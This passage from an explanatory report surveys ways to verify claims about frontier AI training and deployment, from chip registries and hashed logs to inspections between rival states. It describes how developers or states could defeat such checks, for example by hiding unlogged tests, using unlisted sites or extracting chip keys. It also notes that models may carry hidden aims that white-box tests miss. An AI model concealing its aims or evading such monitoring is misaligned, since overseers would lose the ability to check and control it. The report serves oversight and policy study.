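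Satellites can find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. The times in this table assume the same speed as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.

| Number of H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 9½ months |
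| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because a load of 0.1 MW is typical of millions of ordinary businesses. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but it could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

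These results apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000-chip limit for satellites comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. A secret site of that size would also need builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

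### Claims D and E

For claim D, that the training run used the stated data and computation, Northmoor's figure passes the basic check, because the model's size and the chip time give the same total. A dishonest company would make sure the two totals matched, so an auditor should get at least one of the numbers from someone else, such as the electricity supplier. Even then, power and chip counts cannot show which data went into training.

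An audited account of all 50,000 chips would help a great deal in verifying claim E, that no undeclared training is taking place. With an error of 6%, it would leave only 270,000 of the 4.5 million chip-days in doubt, and the amount of computation that could go to secret training would fall from about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 9 × 10²⁴.

The audit would not cover chips that Northmoor keeps in a building it has never declared. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a site too small for satellites to recognize is not much of a threat, because 1,000 chips would take eight years to reach the limit. But the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include limits as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in 29 days.

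## Which claims can each kind of mechanism support, alone and together?

No single mechanism settles all five of Northmoor's claims: that the model in use is the one it tested (A), that the model lacks a given dangerous ability or hidden aim (B), that the company followed its safety procedure (C), that the training run used the stated data and computation (D), and that no undeclared training is taking place (E). For example, chip registries and satellite images may help expose a secret training run (E), but they cannot show whether a manager skipped a safety test (C).

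In the table below, "strong" means that a mechanism would usually settle the claim if the assumption in that row holds. "Partial" means that the mechanism makes the claim more or less likely, or can refute the claim but not confirm it.

| Mechanism | A | B | C | D | E | Main assumption | Readiness in late 2026 | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and disclosure laws | None | None | Partial | None | None | The company describes its conduct honestly | In force | Policies and summaries |
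| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Someone knows of the violation and will report it | In force, but many staff lack protection | Nothing in advance |
| Audit of documents and staff | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | None | The company does not forge or withhold records | Possible now, with few auditors | Internal records; interviews |
| White-box tests | None | Partial | None | None | None | The auditors' methods bring out what the model hides | Possible now, but unreliable | The weights, at least on its own machines |
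| Incident reports | None | Partial | Partial | None | None | The company notices what goes wrong and reports it | Compulsory in some places | A short account of each incident |
| Hashed logs | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None | The entries were true when written | Ready | Hashes, then selected records |
| Recomputing a random sample | Strong | None | None | Strong | None | Any cheating affects a large share of the work | Research systems | Data, code and weights |
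| Zero-knowledge proofs | Strong | Partial | None | None | None | The published commitment matches the tested weights | Prototypes, for answers only | Almost nothing |
| Attestation by secure enclaves | Strong | Partial | None | Partial | None | The owner has not broken into the chips | On sale, for up to eight accelerators together | Hashes of the model and software |
| Audited accounts of computing power | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | The auditor knows about every chip | Proposed | The purpose of each job |
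| Power and network sensors | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | Laboratory results hold for a whole data center | Laboratory tests and small pilots | Measurements of power or traffic |
| Chip registries and satellite images | None | None | None | None | Partial | Factory records are accurate and hidden sites are large | Satellites in use; registries proposed | Number and location of chips |

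Nothing in the table strongly supports claims B or E, because both are claims that something does not exist. The other three are about particular files and events, which leave records.

### People, files and machines

Auditors and employees can find out what people did and why. If Northmoor's managers released a model after a bad test result, an interview may reveal whether they misunderstood the result or ignored it, which a hash cannot show. But the auditor has to judge who is telling the truth, and usually sees only what the company hands over.

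Software mechanisms can support narrower claims more exactly. Two strangers who check the same proof will agree on whether a particular weights file produced a particular output, but the proof doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

Hardware can establish physical facts, such as how many chips a building holds, how much current they draw and, if the chips are trustworthy, which program they ran. But a safe model and a dangerous one of the same size can look identical on a power meter. Arms inspectors rarely had this problem. A 1987 treaty that banned some missiles let the Soviet Union keep its SS-25 but not its SS-20, although the two had the same first stage. Such checks were based on physical measurement, which can't confirm what an AI model will do, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

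*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and European researchers, similarly divides verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It treats the three as complementary and notes that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

### Case one: a regulator and a released model

Suppose Northmoor plans to release a model on June 1. A regulator wants to know whether customers will get the model that the auditor examined (claim A) and whether the company followed its safety procedure (claim C). The evidence could build up as follows.

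1. In April, Northmoor gives the regulator a dated copy of its procedure.
2. On May 1, the auditor receives the final weights, calculates their hash and starts testing them.
3. During May, Northmoor's machines log every safety test as it runs and send the regulator a hash of the log each hour. The log also records who approves the release, and when.
4. The auditor compares the log with the bills for computing time, and interviews the testers and the manager who approved the release.
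5. From June 1, each answer comes with an attestation that contains the hash of the weights. The regulator buys ordinary accounts and checks a random sample of the answers.

If the hash from June matches the one from May, the regulator has good evidence for claim A. Northmoor could defeat the check by extracting a key from one of its own chips, but the regulator can guard against that by having the auditor recompute some of the answers, which does not require trusting the chip.

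The weaker link in Claim C is the completeness of the test log. If an engineer ran the weapons test outside the logging system and left it out because of its score, the hashes would not reveal the omission. To find it, the auditor would need an unusual entry in the computing bills or a person willing to talk.

Suppose the regulator would catch a switched model 95% of the time but a missing test only 40% of the time. If Northmoor wants to get a dangerous model past the regulator, it will hide the test. Better chips that raised the 95% to 99% would make no difference. A whistleblower channel with an independent 30% chance of exposing the missing test would raise the 40% to

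1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58%.

A regulator could set up most of this chain with existing tools, although a California regulator would lack the legal right to inspect the records. Even a complete chain would not reduce the uncertainty about claim B that remained after the auditor's tests.

### Case two: rival states and a limit on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of AI training. The parties would not trust each other, so verification is a key part of the plan. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

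Suppose two rival states agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research says it would help to know where the chips are, how the states use them, and what the resulting models can do. The earlier research, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests a chain of evidence for the first two.

Each state would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that no one could remove any unnoticed. Inspections could start immediately if the states allowed them. Inspectors would compare their count with factory records, because tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

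**Leaving out harmless sites.** Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so they exclude data centers too small for a large training run. But several sites can train one model together over long-distance links. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, or 100,000 in total, could reach the limit in 29 days at the speed used earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip). The states might therefore have to monitor small sites too.

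**Accounting for the rest.** The other state checks a sample of each data center's register of jobs and adds up the unexplained chip time. One forbidden run needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A state with 5 million chips has 450 million chip-days in 90 days. To rule out a forbidden run in that time, the verifier must account for more than 99.3% of those chip-days. Dean and Larsen hope for a 6% error in audits of companies, but here that error would leave enough chip-days unaccounted for to complete nine such runs.

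A state might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then declare a "new" run of the same size that starts from the finished weights. Each declared run would be below the limit, but the model would have received 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The verifier therefore has to trace each model back to random starting weights.

Recomputation can help check both the register and the declared runs, but it requires the model weights, which neither state will send to its rival. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing center that both states guard. The verifying state supplies and operates the chips, while the inspected state controls the surrounding building and makes sure that only a short result, such as "pass", gets out.

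The states could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users, because text takes up little space. At 100,000 tokens a second and four bytes a token, it would send only 400 kilobytes a second. Groups jointly training a model with 500 billion weights would have to exchange about a terabyte of corrections, and each exchange would take 29 days at that speed. One group working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

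New training methods that exchange much less data could get around the slow links, which is why Ansari rated such limits as speculative. The limits still have an advantage over the register of jobs, because inspectors can check a cable without reading any code.

### The weakest link between states

In late 2026, accounting for what running chips do is the weakest part of this chain. Oxford Martin School researchers judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. They argue that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

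With enough access, inspectors could disconnect the fast links at most sites and guard the remaining sites closely. Hidden chips would then be the main weakness in verification, because inspectors cannot install cameras in buildings they have not found. To find them, the verifier would have to rely on factory records, satellites, informants and spies.

The verifier also has to find a violation in time. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that a state gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after the other side has trained and copied the model. Since 100,000 chips can finish the run in 29 days, a monthly inspection might come too late.

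### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to avoid depending on a single method. Each layer is a set of similar methods meant to check the whole chain by itself, from whether declarations are accurate to whether hidden data centers exist.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips sign records of their own work | Use a flaw in the chip, or a back door added by its maker |
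| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Disguise the data or tamper with the devices |
| Power and other sensors | Meters show how hard the chips work, and a trusted computer repeats some of that work | Fake the declared work, or hide extra work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | Involve only a few loyal people |
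| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Choose people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Keep the project secret from them |

States could introduce the last three layers with relatively little preparation. People will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its rival AMD. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors have an advantage because engineers can attach them to existing chips and replace them separately.

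The Oxford Martin School researchers have less confidence in verification through employees, which they consider useful and quick to set up but not reliable enough to support an agreement by itself. This seems the safer assumption when a state can imprison a whistleblower's family. They also think new devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years.

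### When layers add up

If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, together they catch 87.5%, because a violation escapes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Six such checks would catch about 98%.

But suppose all three checks cover only the data centers on a list that the inspected state supplied. One check reads the chips' records, another measures their power and the third repeats some of their work. A training run in a building that is not on the list escapes them all. If 30% of violations took place in such buildings, the three checks would catch

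0.7 × 87.5% ≈ 61%

of all violations, and no number of further checks at the listed sites could raise the figure above 70%. A source that doesn't depend on the list, such as the chip factories' sales records, would be worth more than a fourth check at the same sites. If it exposed half of the hidden runs, the total would rise to about 76%.

A state that understood the verification system would always do a forbidden run at an unlisted site, where it would be least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate a system's chance of catching a violation from its weakest part, unless cheating there would be too costly. They note that this estimate may not hold if a state does half of a forbidden run at listed sites and half in secret, so that neither half is large enough to attract attention. Setting the detection threshold for each part of the system at half the overall limit would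 address this.

Checks that look different can share a weakness. An enclave that tests a model and an enclave that serves it both fail if someone steals their manufacturer's signing key. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a project are loyal to it. The Oxford Martin School researchers describe two technical systems that states could run side by side, one based on the security features in AI chips and the other on new hardware in the network. A flaw in the chips would not affect the network hardware, but both systems would send their results to the same jointly guarded data center, so they would not be fully independent.

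Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly accuses an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so in

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of cases. The parties could require two checks to agree before they accuse anyone, which would cut false accusations to about 0.7%. But the system would then catch only 50% of violations, no better than a single check. It makes more sense to treat one alarm as a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses that starts with a request for clarification and moves through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of the suspect machines.

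### Lessons from arms control

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from science. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

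Governments would have to decide how reliable detection must be for an AI agreement, as they did for a nuclear test ban. An engineer can estimate that a monitor would catch 90% of forbidden runs within a week, but cannot tell a government whether 90% is enough. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and supporters and opponents chose different assumptions about it. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every method that researchers publish for disguising a forbidden run.

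Inspections also reveal secrets. A missile silo is easy to recognize from a distance, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may learn valuable commercial methods. Daley places AI data centers between silos and fermenters. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

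Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. If one state limits access because it fears spying, the other side has more doubts. Politicians on that side use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better AI tools do not necessarily help, because a program that finds hidden training in power records may also work out when a laboratory will finish its next model.

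The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in at least three ways. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, while a country that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept limits. Better algorithms let the same number of chips produce a more capable model each year, whereas a stored warhead does not become more powerful. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a missile, but nobody can be sure that a country has deleted every copy of a model.

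NIPP, an American defense think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping to AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a permanent limit on computing power, but a weaker one to the more modest bargain Daley examines, in which each state announces its large training runs in advance and remains free to carry them out. Both states might value the warning even while they compete.

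Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no verification, and calls this a fragile political choice. The most elaborate verification systems can also end. New START, the last binding agreement that gave the United States and Russia a view of each other's strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

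### Inspectors or technical proof?

People who want an agreement disagree about whether it has to wait for better technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that it does not. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the machines, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. This would let them check compliance with rules that can't be checked with a power meter, such as a ban on AI systems that design better AI systems without human involvement.

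One objection is that the inspectors would learn the companies' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal most of those secrets by bribing employees or breaking into networks. It also notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

That precedent supports a narrower kind of inspection than the one AI Frontiers proposes. Inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, but reading an AI company's code would show them the design. The argument about theft is also weaker for data centers that do military or intelligence work, because governments protect that work more carefully than commercial secrets. Inspectors at known laboratories would not find a hidden one, so AI Frontiers, too, relies on chipmakers' records, satellite images and electricity use.

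Others want proof that does not require a rival's staff on site. According to Lawfare, privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise favors records that reveal tampering and cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check. But cryptographers have so far produced practical proofs for single answers from a model, not for a national training program.

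Engineers are testing hardware that might close part of this gap. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot system, which uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo builds such tools and so benefits from demand for them, but it also says states should combine them with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

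The two camps therefore disagree more about where to begin than about the final system. Within one country, starting with institutions makes sense because a regulator can punish a company for lying and does not want to steal its designs. Between rival countries, inspectors could start with tasks that reveal little, such as counting chips, sealing fast links and confirming that machines are off. Checking the details of permitted training will probably have to wait for devices that both sides trust.

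Current diplomacy has not reached either stage. At their meeting in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither includes verification or enforcement. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the talks to prepare verification measures. Scientists from many countries similarly developed and tried out ways to detect nuclear tests before governments agreed on the 1996 test ban treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley warns that an equivalent for AI would have to move in much shorter cycles.
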